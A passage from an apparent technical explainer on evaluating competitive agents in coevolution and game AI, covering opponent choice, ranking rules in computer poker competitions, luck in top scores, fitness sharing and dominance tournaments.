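F(A¹ᵢ | O²ⱼ) − F(A¹ᵢ | O¹ⱼ)

where F(A | O) is the score of agent A against opponent O. The published equation subtracts in the opposite order, but the explanation that accompanies the results uses this one. A positive value counts in favor of method 1, because its agents do better against the other method's opponents than against their own.

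Because the agents are the same in both terms, the difference comes from the opponents. For example, Generalist predators scored 0.12 higher against Archive prey than against Generalist prey. This shows that the Generalist prey were harder to catch, not that the Generalist predators were better hunters. Comparing the predators requires the reverse test, in which Generalist prey scored 0.27 higher against Archive predators than against Generalist predators. An evaluator who reports only one of these values has compared only the prey or only the predators.

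Nolfi and Pagliuca also played all 40 predators against all 40 prey, which gives every agent the same opponents and makes the averages easier to interpret.

| Training method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Ten-population Archive | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist was significantly better than each of the other methods on both sides, and the ten-population Archive was significantly better than the ordinary one. The difference between Maxsolve and Archive could be due to chance.

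The master tournaments supported Generalist's place in this ranking. Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten phases and tested the final robots against opponents from every phase. Generalist's robots scored higher the older their opponents were, all the way back to the first generation. With Archive and Maxsolve, this held only for the last four phases. With the ten-population Archive, it held for the last three phases for predators and the last five for prey. All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only Generalist did so without setbacks.

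Two of the ten Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey champions from the other methods, and two Generalist prey did equally well against the other methods' predators. But scores varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations of about 0.4 on a scale from zero to one, so even good robots did very badly in some matches. One Generalist predator that usually hunted well started spinning on the spot when a certain prey moved back and forth in front of it. A prey from the ten-population Archive defeated another predator by circling it counterclockwise, which repeatedly triggered the same easily avoided attack.

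Such weaknesses may be impossible to avoid completely. Nolfi and Floreano took the best robots from most of their experiments and evolved new opponents from scratch against each one. In every case, the new opponents came to beat their target almost every time, although the target had done well against the champions of a whole run. In one experiment, with more obstacles and different sensors, eight of ten attempts to evolve a predator against a fixed prey failed. These failures did not prove that the prey was unbeatable, because nearly all the early predators scored zero, as happens in disengagement. Predators that had coevolved with such prey caught them at least a quarter of the time in nine of ten runs.

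### Opponents written by people

Opponents from outside the training system can reveal weaknesses that independent runs share. The programming game Core War is a convenient test because people have been writing programs for it since 1984. Two or more programs run in the same simulated memory, where they can overwrite each other's instructions, and the last one running wins.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise such programs, while an evolutionary algorithm kept the better ones. In their first experiment, they evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written programs. Of the human programs, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one specialist, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of them.

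The higher figure describes the whole collection of specialists, not any one program in it. A human program counts as covered if at least one specialist can match it, so adding specialists can raise the figure but never lower it, even if they are weak against every other opponent. For someone who has to enter a single program in a contest, the lower figure is more useful, and that program's own results are more useful still.

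Kumar and colleagues then ran the evolution in rounds. Each new program competed against winners of earlier rounds, and a setting K determined how many it faced. They started 96 separate runs from different human programs and tested each winner against 317 human-written programs not used for training. The average winner beat or tied a growing share of these programs over the rounds for every value of K, even when each program trained only against its immediate predecessor. One of the better programs beat 80.1% of the human-written programs and tied another 4.4%.

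A longer history mainly reduced cycles. Kumar and colleagues counted the cycles of three winners and found 77% fewer with K = 10 than with K = 1. Tests against human-written opponents were needed to show that the programs were also getting better in general, since a run without cycles can still produce agents that do well only against each other.

The winners from different runs also came to have more similar results against the human programs, although their code remained as varied as before. An evaluator who uses winners from independent runs as opponents may therefore get less variety than their number suggests, even with 96 runs.

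Outside opponents are also biased. A collection of human-written programs contains the styles that people preferred, and may include many versions of the popular ones. A high win rate against it predicts success against similar programs, but not necessarily against a new type of opponent.

### Random opponents

Random opponents are easy to produce in large numbers, and no agent can have an advantage from having already played related opponents. A high win rate against them shows that an agent can handle many different situations. But most random opponents play poorly, so the win rate doesn't show how the agent will do against good players.

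Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues measured this difference in the board game Othello in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (2013). Their programs assign a weight to each of the 64 squares and choose the move that leads to the best total. They compared five training methods, with 120 runs of a million games each. Each final program played 50,000 games against programs with random weights, and then the programs from each method played those from all the other methods. A draw counted as half a win.

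| Training opponents | Score against random programs | Score against the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Second population and random programs | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| Own population and random programs | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Own population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Second population only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

The programs trained only against random opponents scored highest against random opponents but came fourth of five in the tournament. They lost narrowly to the programs trained only within their own population, which had scored six points lower against random opponents.

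To explain this, Jaśkowski and colleagues drew what they call a performance profile. They generated 500,000 random programs and measured each one's strength by its score over 2,000 games against other random programs. They then grouped the programs by strength and plotted an agent's score against each group. The profile replaces a single win rate with a curve showing how quickly an agent's results decline as its opponents get better.

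Programs trained only on random opponents did very well against weak and average ones, scoring about 90% against those with a strength of 40%. But their scores fell steeply as opponents got stronger, and at a strength of about 68% they scored the same as programs trained against both their own population and random opponents. Few random opponents are that strong, so the decline hardly affects the overall average.

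The profile also shows the limits of random sampling. None of the 500,000 random programs reached a strength of 80%, while the evolved programs averaged between 80% and 86.5% on the same scale. The test therefore included practically no opponents as good as the agents being tested. Jaśkowski and colleagues suggest adding evolved programs to fill in the missing part of the curve, but note that this introduces an unknown bias. They also say that neither ranking is right in general. The choice between them depends on which opponents the agent will face, and this is usually unknown.

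*Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) analyses a game in which random opponents are nearly useless. In a series of challenges, one player poses a challenge in one of two forms, and the other answers it correctly or incorrectly. The players swap roles only after a wrong answer. Whoever has the answering role at the end wins.

Suppose there are 100 challenges, and an agent gets the last 20 right in both forms but all the others wrong. If it enters the last 20 in the answering role, it keeps that role and wins. If not, it takes over the role as soon as the opponent makes a mistake. A random opponent wins only if it answers all 20 correctly, which has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance. The agent therefore wins more than 99.9999% of its games against random opponents, but it loses every game to an opponent that always answers correctly.

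Learning the other 80 answers would raise the win rate against random opponents by less than one in a million, too little for selection or a test of realistic size to detect. Benford and Lehre prove that evolution against random opponents almost certainly needs a number of games that grows exponentially with the number of challenges, n. They also prove that about n² games, apart from logarithmic factors, are enough with high probability for a coevolutionary algorithm that preserves some variety. The opponents in that algorithm improve along with the agents, so they make fewer mistakes late in the game and expose errors in the earlier answers.

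This game is an extreme case, because a single late mistake by the opponent can undo any number of earlier mistakes by the agent. But many games share this property to some degree. For example, a chess program with poor openings can still beat every beginner if it plays well after the beginner blunders.

### Fixed pools and the number of games

Each opponent an evaluator chooses has to play enough games. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents by self-play in a physical simulation of badminton. To test one training run, Ding saved 30 versions of the agent at regular intervals and used them as a fixed pool of opponents. Each tested version played 200 rallies against each one.

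With 200 rallies, a measured win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A version that wins 55% of its 200 rallies against an opponent may still be the weaker player. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,400 rallies for each pair. The average over all 30 opponents has a margin of just over one point because it is based on 6,000 rallies.

Ding finds the full table of results more informative than the average. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but some did well against recent opponents and poorly against an older style. An evaluator can trust a pattern in such a table if it extends over many neighbouring cells. A single odd cell may be luck, since one or two of the 30 results in a typical row will differ from the true value by more than seven points.

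Ding also used fixed pools to compare two ways of training. Agents that trained mostly against recent versions stopped improving after about three million steps. Others switched at that point to a broader mix, with 70% of their opponents drawn from the whole history of the run, and kept improving until five or six million. The averages over five runs support this difference, although individual runs varied. However, the test pool also consisted of saved versions, which were more familiar to the agents trained on the broader mix. Part of their advantage might disappear against opponents from an unrelated run.

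A fixed pool is more reliable for measuring the effect of a single change to an agent. After each shot, Ding's agents choose where to move while the opponent prepares a return. Ding replaced this choice with a rule that always sends the player to the middle of the court, and left the choice of shots unchanged. Both versions then played the same pool, and the original ended up about 250 points ahead on an Elo-type scale, which corresponds to winning about 81% of rallies between the two. Bias in the pool could still affect the size of this gap, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two agents that choose shots the same way.

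## Adding up the wins

To rank agents from a table of game results, most evaluators add up each agent's wins. Ranking agents this way can put one first even though it usually loses to the agent in second place.

Suppose agent B beats agent A in 60% of their games. A beats each of the weak agents in the pool 95% of the time, and B beats each of them 80%. If every pair plays the same number of games, the overall win rates of A and B depend on how many weak agents there are.

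| Weak agents in the pool | Win rate of A | Win rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 77.8% |

B leads with one weak agent and A leads with two or more, although nobody's play has changed. With n weak agents, A is ahead if

n · (0.95 − 0.80) > 0.60 − 0.40

The left side is A's advantage from the games against weak agents, which grows with each weak agent added to the pool. The right side is B's advantage from its games against A, which stays the same. With seven weak agents, A would be ahead even if it lost every game to B.

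Pools often contain many weak agents because a training run leaves behind hundreds of early versions. Beating several copies of one program also adds as many wins to an agent's total as beating the same number of different programs. Copies can distort Elo ratings too.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by counting the opponents an agent beats instead of the games it wins. Both A and B beat all the weak agents, and B also beats A, so B leads by one no matter how many weak agents there are. But winning 51% of the games against an opponent then counts as much as winning 99%, even though a narrow win may be luck.

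### Two ways to score a poker competition

The same problem occurs in practice. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked its entrants under two rules, which often produced different rankings. Most events used heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em, either limit, with fixed bet sizes, or no-limit, where players could bet up to their whole stack of chips. AAAI, the artificial intelligence association that hosted the competition, named two aims in its announcement for 2007, which were to beat any opponent head to head and to exploit weaker opponents for more money.

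The total bankroll rule is meant to reward exploitation, so it ranks programs by their average winnings over all opponents. The instant run-off rule instead rewards head-to-head strength by repeatedly removing whichever programs did worst against the current pool (Rubin and Watson, 2011, *Computer poker*).

The no-limit event in *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) shows how this works. Each pair of its four programs played 100,000 hands. The table gives the programs' average winnings per hand, in a betting unit called the small bet.

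| Program | Against all opponents | After removing Ballarat | After removing Tartanian2-Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2-Beta | 1.378 | −0.618 | – |
| BluffBot 3.0 | 1.023 | 0.251 | −0.109 |
| Hyperborean08 | 0.954 | 0.367 | 0.109 |
| Ballarat | −3.355 | – | – |

Tartanian2-Beta won 5.4 small bets per hand from Ballarat, more than twice what either of the other two programs won from it, but it lost to both of them. With Ballarat's matches excluded, Tartanian2-Beta had the worst average, so it was eliminated next. Hyperborean08 had beaten BluffBot, so it won the run-off. The organisers worked out these results without any extra hands, and the top three finished in the reverse order of their total winnings.

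A program that wins money from every opponent, known as a Condorcet winner, always wins such a run-off. One player's winnings are the other's losses, so the remaining programs' averages add up to zero. The Condorcet winner's average is positive, so some other program must have a negative average and is eliminated first. In the example with A and B, the run-off would remove the weak agents and then A.

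If the best programs beat each other in a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, and the result of the run-off can depend on which other programs enter. In rock-paper-scissors with two rock players, one paper player and one scissors player, scissors has the worst total and goes out, and paper then beats both rocks. If a second scissors player enters instead of the second rock player, paper goes out first and rock wins.

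### Where the winnings came from

In the 2008 limit event, each pair of the nine programs played 60,000 hands. The organisers ranked the programs once by total winnings and once by the number of opponents they beat. They used the run-off technique for the second ranking too. The last column of the table shows the averages without the two weakest programs, GUS and Dr. Sahbak.

| Program | Average winnings per hand | Opponents beaten and lost to | Average without the two weakest |
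|---|---|---|---|
| GS4-Beta | 0.201 | 4–4 | 0.033 |
| Hyperborean08-Online | 0.194 | 6–2 | 0.069 |
| Hyperborean08-Equilibrium | 0.181 | 8–0 | 0.067 |
| Fell Omen 2 | 0.163 | 6–2 | 0.050 |
| GGValuta | 0.159 | 6–2 | 0.054 |
| PokeMinnLimit2 | 0.145 | 3–5 | −0.142 |

GS4-Beta had the highest total winnings but lost to all four programs directly below it in the table. About 88% of its net winnings came from GUS and Dr. Sahbak, and without those two it drops to fifth place. PokeMinnLimit2 depended on them even more. It won almost 1.3 small bets per hand from Dr. Sahbak and lost to every program above it.

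Counting opponents beaten also has a weakness, because it treats a win within the margin of error like any other win. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium has a perfect record, but it beat Hyperborean08-Online by only 0.002 small bets per hand, with an error of 0.014. A replay could easily go the other way. The three programs with six wins form a cycle, in which Hyperborean08-Online beat Fell Omen 2, Fell Omen 2 beat GGValuta, and GGValuta beat Hyperborean08-Online. All three margins are smaller than their errors, so the cycle may be due to chance.

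The two rules also disagreed in later years. In 2010, PULPO won the heads-up limit event on total bankroll and Rockhopper won the run-off, according to the Computer Poker Research Group (2010) at the University of Alberta. Neither program reached the top three under the other rule. In no-limit, Carnegie Mellon University's Tartanian4 came first on total bankroll and third in the run-off, while Alberta's HyperboreanNL came third on total bankroll and first in the run-off. But both of these teams entered a separate version for each rule, so differences between the versions may explain part of the disagreement. The 2008 results show the effect of the rules more clearly because both rankings use the same games.

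Thirteen programs took part in the 2017 no-limit event, and Intermission won under both ranking rules. On total bankroll, it won 330 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, and PokerBot5 came second with 327. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) reports only a little over 65% confidence in this order.

PokerBot5 came fifth in the run-off. It lost an average of 209 thousandths per hand to the four programs that finished above it, so it must have won roughly 600 from each of the other eight. The second figure is approximate because two teams entered different versions of their programs under the two rules.

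Waugh thought that settling the order of the top two programs by total bankroll would take too many hands. Each program's total depends on its matches against all 12 opponents, so a more precise total requires more hands against each of them. The last step of a run-off depends only on the match between the two remaining programs.

### When total winnings is the right goal

Total winnings is the right measure if the agent will later face the same mix of opponents and its owner cares about the average result. Someone who enters a program in games with one B and eight weak players should choose A, which will win 88.9% of its games even though it usually loses to B. Coevolution researchers call this goal maximum expected utility, which means the best expected result against a randomly chosen opponent.

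The measure is less useful if the mix of players may change. If the weak players run out of money and leave, only A and B remain, and A loses to B. The run-off works like a series of such departures, so it suits an evaluator who expects only strong opponents to stay. It also makes it much less useful to enter a second program that loses on purpose, because the run-off will probably remove that program early.

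The rules favor different styles of play. Many poker programs approximate a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like this is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average if the players take turns in each seat. Rubin and Watson explain that such a program limits its own losses but wins less from weak opponents than it could. A program that goes after an opponent's weaknesses can win more, but it has to leave the equilibrium and becomes open to exploitation itself. (Neither rule measures exploitability, which Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, calculate separately.)

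In the 2012 no-limit event, Hyperborean lost no one-on-one matches and won the run-off, but it came second on total bankroll to Little.Rock, which had taken a lot of chips from some of the weaker entrants. A member of Hyperborean's team reported this in IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, and noted that Hyperborean was not designed to exploit weaknesses.

Trying to exploit opponents only helps if they have weaknesses. In the same year's limit event, scored on total bankroll, the Alberta team entered a program that adapted its strategy to each opponent during play. It won more from a few opponents but finished only fourth, and the IEEE Spectrum post's author thought the equilibrium program would often have done better. He suspected that many of the other entrants were close to equilibrium themselves. Adaptation might have worked better against different entrants. *Online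 Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) found that its adaptive program would have won the 2011 event for exploiting opponents in limit poker.

A total also depends heavily on a few very large results. At the first competition, in 2006, a program called Teddy beat BluffBot, which finished second on total winnings, but came last of four because it lost almost 1.2 small bets per hand to Monash BPP. Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* lists Monash BPP as losing to both of its other opponents, including BluffBot. If the organisers had counted only opponents beaten, BluffBot, Monash BPP and Teddy would have tied with one win each.

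### Luck and the top scorer

Sorting agents by their wins also favors lucky ones. In the earlier example of 100 equal agents that each play 100 even games, the best record is about 62 wins. With 500 agents, it is about 65.

If 500 agents each play 100 games with a true win rate of 50%, each agent's measured win rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 500 will on average be about three standard deviations above the mean, or about 65%. About 14 of the agents will win at least 60 games.

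Among 500 average agents, we should expect about one to win 65 or more of its 100 games. Someone who sees only that agent's record may find it convincing, because the chance of a single average agent doing this is about 1 in 570. If a coevolving population of this size plays 100 games per agent in every generation, its champion will score about 65% each time, even if the agents learn nothing.

When agents differ in strength, picking the top scorer still finds a good one, but its score overstates its true win rate. Suppose the agents' true win rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. The best of 500 records will then be about 71%, but the agent with that record will have a true win rate of about 61% on average. The best agent in the population probably has a true win rate of about 65%, so the top scorer is usually a different agent.

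Evaluators can correct for this by playing fresh games after the selection and reporting only those. The first round of 500 agents takes 50,000 games. Playing another 2,500 with the winner adds only 5% to that total and gives a win rate with a margin of error of about two points. Getting the same margin without a second round would require every agent to play 2,500 games, or 1.25 million in total. Even then, the best of 500 equal agents would score about 53% by luck.

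The evaluator must leave the old games out of the new win rate. If an agent wins 65 of its first 100 games and 50 of 100 fresh ones, the combined win rate is 57.5%, which still includes half of the original luck. Replaying several candidates and reporting the best result brings the problem back. If ten equal agents each play 100 fresh games, the best will score about 58%. An evaluator can use such a round to narrow down the candidates, but the final winner needs another set of games.

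Fresh games also have to be independent of each other. After the 2016 poker competition, the organisers ran additional matches to separate the top four no-limit programs, but every match used the same sequence of cards. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, traced this to the numbers that determined the shuffles, which were in a format the dealing program did not expect, and withdrew the results. Spice (2016), in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*, reported the original results, in which Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 came first on total bankroll but third in the run-off. A later article by Spice and Froelich, *Carnegie Mellon "Baby Tartanian8" Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*, reports that it came first under both rules.

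Repeating cards on purpose can be useful if the players switch seats. In the competition's duplicate matches, two programs play a sequence of hands, the organisers erase the programs' memories, and the programs play the same cards again from the opposite seats. Good cards then help both sides equally. But each match needs a new sequence, and even many hands may not produce a clear winner. The Computer Poker Research Group reported no statistically significant margin between Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot in the 2014 no-limit run-off.

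Playing new games corrects for luck but not for the choice of opponents. If A and B play the same eight weak agents again, A will still lead.

### Sharing the credit for a win

Instead of changing the opponents, one can change how much each win counts. Rosin and Belew proposed competitive fitness sharing in the same 1997 paper as the hall of fame. It divides the credit for beating an opponent among all the agents that beat it. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, give the formula as

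F(i) = Σ 1/N(j)

where the sum runs over every opponent j that agent i beats, and N(j) is the number of agents that beat j.

Suppose five agents play four opponents. Four of the agents, the generalists, each beat opponents 1, 2 and 3 but lose to opponent 4. The fifth agent, the specialist, beats only opponent 4. By win count, each generalist scores 3 and the specialist scores 1. With fitness sharing, the generalists split the credit for each win four ways, so each scores 3 × ¼ = 0.75. The specialist scores 1 because no other agent shares the credit for beating opponent 4.

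Fitness sharing therefore keeps the specialist in the population, whereas a plain win count would probably eliminate it. Its offspring can combine its ability to beat opponent 4 with the generalists' abilities. This is useful for training, but it doesn't make the specialist a better player, since it loses to three of the four opponents. Lubberts and Miikkulainen used shared fitness for selection but chose the champions for their hall of fame by the plain number of wins.

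Fitness sharing also gives easy wins less weight, because an opponent that all agents beat adds the same small amount to every score. But it corrects only for similar agents, not for similar opponents. If there are eight copies of opponent 4, the specialist earns eight points for a single ability.

Lubberts and Miikkulainen tested fitness sharing by evolving neural networks that played Go on a small board. They also used the hall of fame and shared sampling, which picks varied opponents by looking for ones that succeed where those already chosen fail. With all three techniques, the networks took an average of seven generations to beat the program GNU Go. They took 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling, and 29 without fitness sharing.

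Fitness sharing thus made the largest difference in speed. However, the standard the networks reached was low. GNU Go was apparently not designed for such small boards, and human players could still beat the networks easily. The experiment shows that fitness sharing helped the networks reach this standard sooner, but it doesn't show that fitness sharing would have led to stronger players in the end.

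Fitness sharing does not fix disengagement, because if every agent beats every opponent, their scores are still equal. Cartlidge and Bullock note that few other standard remedies in coevolution address this problem.

### Comparing scores with true quality

To find out which way of adding up wins is most accurate, researchers need a problem small enough that they can measure each solution's true quality. In *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, Yo and de Jong used a puzzle about a row of nine cells, each on or off. A solution is a rule that repeatedly updates each cell based on its own state and those of the two nearest cells on each side. The rule should turn all cells on if most were on at the start, and all off otherwise.

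There are only 512 possible starting rows, so Yo and de Jong could test every solution on all of them. They defined its true fitness as the share it solved. During coevolution, however, 100 solutions competed against a changing population of just 64 starting rows, which earned fitness when solutions failed on them. The experiment compared four scores for the solutions:

- The average score is the share of the current rows that a solution solves, which is an ordinary win rate.
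- The weighted score gives each row a weight of one divided by the number of solutions that solve it. This is competitive fitness sharing, rescaled to run from zero to one.
- Average informativeness combines 70% of the average score with 30% of a score for distinctions. A solution makes a distinction between two rows if it solves one and fails on the other.
- Weighted informativeness is calculated in the same way, but a distinction counts for less if many solutions make it.

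Distinctions could not serve as a score on their own, because a perfect solution solves every row and makes none. In the five-agent example, each generalist makes three distinctions, between opponent 4 and each of the opponents it beats. The specialist also makes three, but in the opposite direction. The four generalists share credit for the same three distinctions, so each gets 0.75, while the specialist gets 3.

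Yo and de Jong rescale the distinction scores so that the lowest becomes zero and the highest becomes one. The final scores are then

Generalist: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.525

Specialist: 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.475

Weighted informativeness gives the specialist a good chance of surviving but, unlike fitness sharing, still ranks the generalists first.

The experiment measured the accuracy of each score with objective fitness correlation, which de Jong had introduced. It is the correlation, across the population, between the score used for selection and true fitness. A value of one means that the two agree perfectly, apart from scale. A value of zero means that they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means that selection tends to favor worse solutions.

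The correlation started high for all four scores because the first 64 rows were a random sample of all possible rows. It fell as the rows evolved and became less representative, and was negative in some generations of individual runs. De Jong had found in earlier tests that the correlation varies considerably during a run and is high when the solutions are really improving.

Weighted informativeness had the highest correlation throughout and produced the best solutions, averaged over ten runs. The weighted score did somewhat better than the average score on both measures. True fitness in this experiment is itself a win rate, taken over all 512 rows. So even when the goal was a high win rate across all possible opponents, the win rate against the current opponents was not the best guide for selection.

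Coevolution also needed only an eighth as many tests per generation as complete testing, which tried all 512 rows. For the same number of tests, coevolution found better solutions whichever of the four scores it used. With weighted informativeness, it even improved as fast per generation as complete testing did.

The advantage of weighted informativeness is less certain than the published statistics suggest. Yo and de Jong report p-values as small as 10⁻⁸¹, but their tests treat successive generations as independent evidence. Solutions inherit most of their features from the previous generation, so the effective sample size is closer to the ten runs than to the 200 generations. The differences among the other three scores are even weaker. With rows of 11 cells, the average score, the weighted score and average informativeness led to solutions of similar quality.

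In a second problem, evolved programs had to determine whether a string of six digits contained an odd number of ones. Weighted informativeness again did best among the four scores, but this time complete testing beat all the coevolutionary methods, and the objective fitness correlation showed no clear pattern. Yo and de Jong suspect that their setup suited this problem less well because the solutions were tree-shaped programs of varying size, while the tests were simple strings.

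## Comparing two agents directly

An evaluator who wants to know which of two agents is better can have them play each other. Stanley and Miikkulainen argue for this in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* because counting beaten opponents can hide the result of a direct match. A master tournament counts how many opponents each agent beats, regardless of which ones, so if agent A beats 499 of 500 opponents and agent B beats 498, A ranks first even if B beats A.

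However, this example always contains a cycle. B loses to two opponents and A loses to only one, so at least one agent, X, beats B but loses to A. A therefore beats X, X beats B, and B beats A. The same happens in any full table without ties whenever B beats A without having the higher win count. If B also beat everyone A beats, its count would be higher, so some third agent must lose to A and beat B. Someone who replaces A with B gets an agent that beats A but loses to X, and the direct match doesn't show whether that is an improvement.

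This argument applies only to counts of opponents beaten. Counts of games won can rank the loser of a direct match above the winner even when there is no cycle, as they did with the weak agents in the previous section.

### Condorcet winners and Copeland scores

An agent's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats head to head. A Condorcet winner beats all the others, so among 501 agents it has a Copeland score of 500. If the pool in the example above consists of A, B and 499 others, A has the highest Copeland score, with 499, but there is no Condorcet winner, because A loses to B, B loses to two of the others, and everyone else loses to A.

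Beretta, Nardini and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Finding Champions in Tournament Graphs*, use the name "Copeland winner" for the player that wins the most matches. Every pool has at least one, though several agents may tie. (Voting theory offers other ways to rank a population that has no Condorcet winner.)

A Condorcet winner wins more than half its games against every other agent, so its average win rate is always above 50%, but it can still be much lower than another agent's. Suppose agent C beats each of the ten other agents in a pool 51% of the time. Agent D, one of the ten, wins 49% of its games against C and 99% against each of the other nine. C is the Condorcet winner with an average of 51%, while D averages 94%. C is the better choice for a match against D, but most people would choose D for almost any other purpose.

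Looking for a Condorcet winner takes far fewer matches than filling in the whole table. With 500 agents, the evaluator can go through them in any order, always keeping the winner of the last match to play the next agent. The agent left after 499 matches must be the Condorcet winner if there is one, because a Condorcet winner never loses. The evaluator then checks it against the agents it has not yet played, which brings the total to at most 997 matches, compared with 124,750 for the full table. Finding a Copeland winner is harder, since an agent that loses a match may still have the highest score. Beretta and colleagues look for algorithms that find one with few matches, for use in search and recommendation systems.

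### The dominance tournament

Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament applies head-to-head comparison to a whole training run. It produces a list of champions, each of which beats all the champions before it on the list:

1. Put the champion of the first generation on the list.
2. Play the champion of the next generation against the champions on the list, one at a time.
3. If it loses any of these comparisons, stop and leave it out.
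4. If it wins all of them, add it to the end of the list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last generation.

Each entry is called a dominance level. Suppose the champions of a run play rock, paper and scissors in turn.

| Generation | Champion | Result against the list | Added? | List afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | Yes | Rock |
| 2 | Paper | Beats rock | Yes | Rock, paper |
| 3 | Scissors | Beats paper, loses to rock | No | Rock, paper |
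| 4 | Rock | Ties with rock, loses to paper | No | Rock, paper |

The list stays at two levels however long the cycle continues. A developer who compared each champion only with the one before it would see a win every time.

The entries on the list cannot form a cycle, but this does not guarantee that they get better in any other sense. In the number game described earlier, a match compares two agents on the coordinate where they differ least, and the higher number wins. Suppose the champions of a run are

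(11, 11), (12, 9), (13, 7), (14, 5), (15, 3), (16, 1)

Each agent beats all the earlier ones, because any two of them differ less in their first number than in their second, so the dominance tournament adds all six to its list. But if an agent's true quality is the sum of its two numbers, quality falls from 22 for the first agent to 17 for the last. The last agent also loses to (5, 5), which has a total of 10 and which the first agent beats easily. The tournament's result is correct, since every entry does beat its predecessors, but tests against agents outside the list would show that the run is getting worse.

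### The robot duel

Stanley and Miikkulainen tried the method on a duel between two simulated robots. The robots start on opposite sides of a room, facing away from each other. Moving uses energy, and eating food restores it. When the robots collide, the one with more energy wins. Each robot can sense the difference between its own energy and its opponent's, and has to decide when to eat, when to chase and when to run away.

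A neural network controlled each robot. The researchers evolved these networks with NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over time. Each run had two populations and lasted 500 generations. In training, a network played both sides of the room against 12 opponents from the other population. Four were the champions of that population's best species, and eight came from a hall of fame.

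For the dominance tournament, the champions of the two populations first played each other to decide the champion of the generation. Every comparison consisted of 288 games, and whichever agent won more counted as superior. In the 13 full runs, the lists reached between 11 and 19 levels, averaging about 15.

Some of these levels could be due to luck. If all champions in a run were equally good, every comparison would be a coin toss. The second champion would have a one in two chance of joining the list. With two entries, the chance would be one in four, and each further entry would halve it. At these odds, about nine levels would appear in 500 generations without any progress, and reaching 15 would take roughly 33,000 generations.

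The margins are even better evidence of progress. Between neighbouring levels, the higher-level network won about 50 more games than its opponent on average, or roughly 169 to 119 if none were drawn. When the networks were 15 levels apart, it won about 200 more. If the networks were equally strong, the winner of a 288-game match would lead by only about 14 games on average, whatever the distance between their levels.

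One of these duels also shows what the better networks had learned. Two robots had similar amounts of energy, and two pieces of food were left. One robot hurried to the nearer piece and then set off toward the last one. The other was closer to the last piece, so it sat still, although this briefly left it with less energy. It reached the last piece first and had more energy when the robots met.

### Comparing runs by their lists

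To test whether growing networks had an advantage, Stanley and Miikkulainen also did 20 runs in which the networks kept a fixed structure or started large and shrank. They played the last entry on each run's list against every entry on the growing networks' lists. They also played the growing networks against each other's lists. An agent's score on a list was the highest level it beat, divided by the number of levels. For example, an agent that beat the 13th of 15 levels but none above it scored 86.7%.

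| Networks | Runs | Average score | Growing networks did equally well by generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 13 | 91.4% | – |
| Fixed, with the structure of the best growing network | 5 | 82.4% | 193 |
| Fixed, five hidden neurons | 7 | 80.3% | 159 |
| Shrinking | 5 | 57.3% | 56 |
| Fixed, ten hidden neurons | 3 | 40.4% | 24 |

None of the fixed networks with ten hidden neurons beat the last entry of any growing run. Those with five did better, but they never beat the last entries of the two best growing runs.

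All the lists used as tests came from growing networks, so the tests may have favored other growing networks if these tend to play in similar ways. Testing every network on lists from the fixed and shrinking networks too would have removed this doubt. The possible bias matters little for the networks with ten hidden neurons, because their losses were so one-sided, but it could explain part of the nine-point gap between the growing networks and the best fixed ones.

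The number of levels in a list was a poor guide to strength. The shrinking networks averaged 23 levels, and one run reached 30, yet they scored far below the growing networks, which averaged 15. The shrinking networks' levels appeared in quick bursts of tiny improvements, so each one meant less. Levels were also a poor guide within the 13 growing runs. Taking the runs in the order the researchers list them, the correlation between levels and scores is practically zero, and a run with 17 levels scored 81.8% while the run with 11 scored 96.9%. Comparing two runs by their number of levels therefore repeats the mistake of comparing agents by their number of wins.

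### What the method saves

Stanley and Miikkulainen state that a dominance tournament needs significantly fewer comparisons than a master tournament. In a run of 500 generations that ends with 15 levels, playing every generation's champion against every other takes 124,750 comparisons, or about 36 million games at 288 games per comparison. The dominance tournament takes at most 7,380 comparisons, which happens if the first 15 champions all join the list and every later one loses only to the last opponent it meets. It takes as few as 590 if every unsuccessful champion loses its first comparison. Testing each new champion first against the entry most likely to beat it, which is often the latest one, therefore reduces the number of comparisons.

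A master tournament can need as few comparisons as a dominance tournament if it leaves out most champions. Miconi and Channon sampled every tenth generation, which would mean 1,225 comparisons for a single series of 500 champions. Their version can miss a champion between two samples, while a dominance tournament tests every champion. However, their version keeps the results of all the sampled champions, including those that a dominance tournament leaves out.

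### Order, specialists and outside opponents

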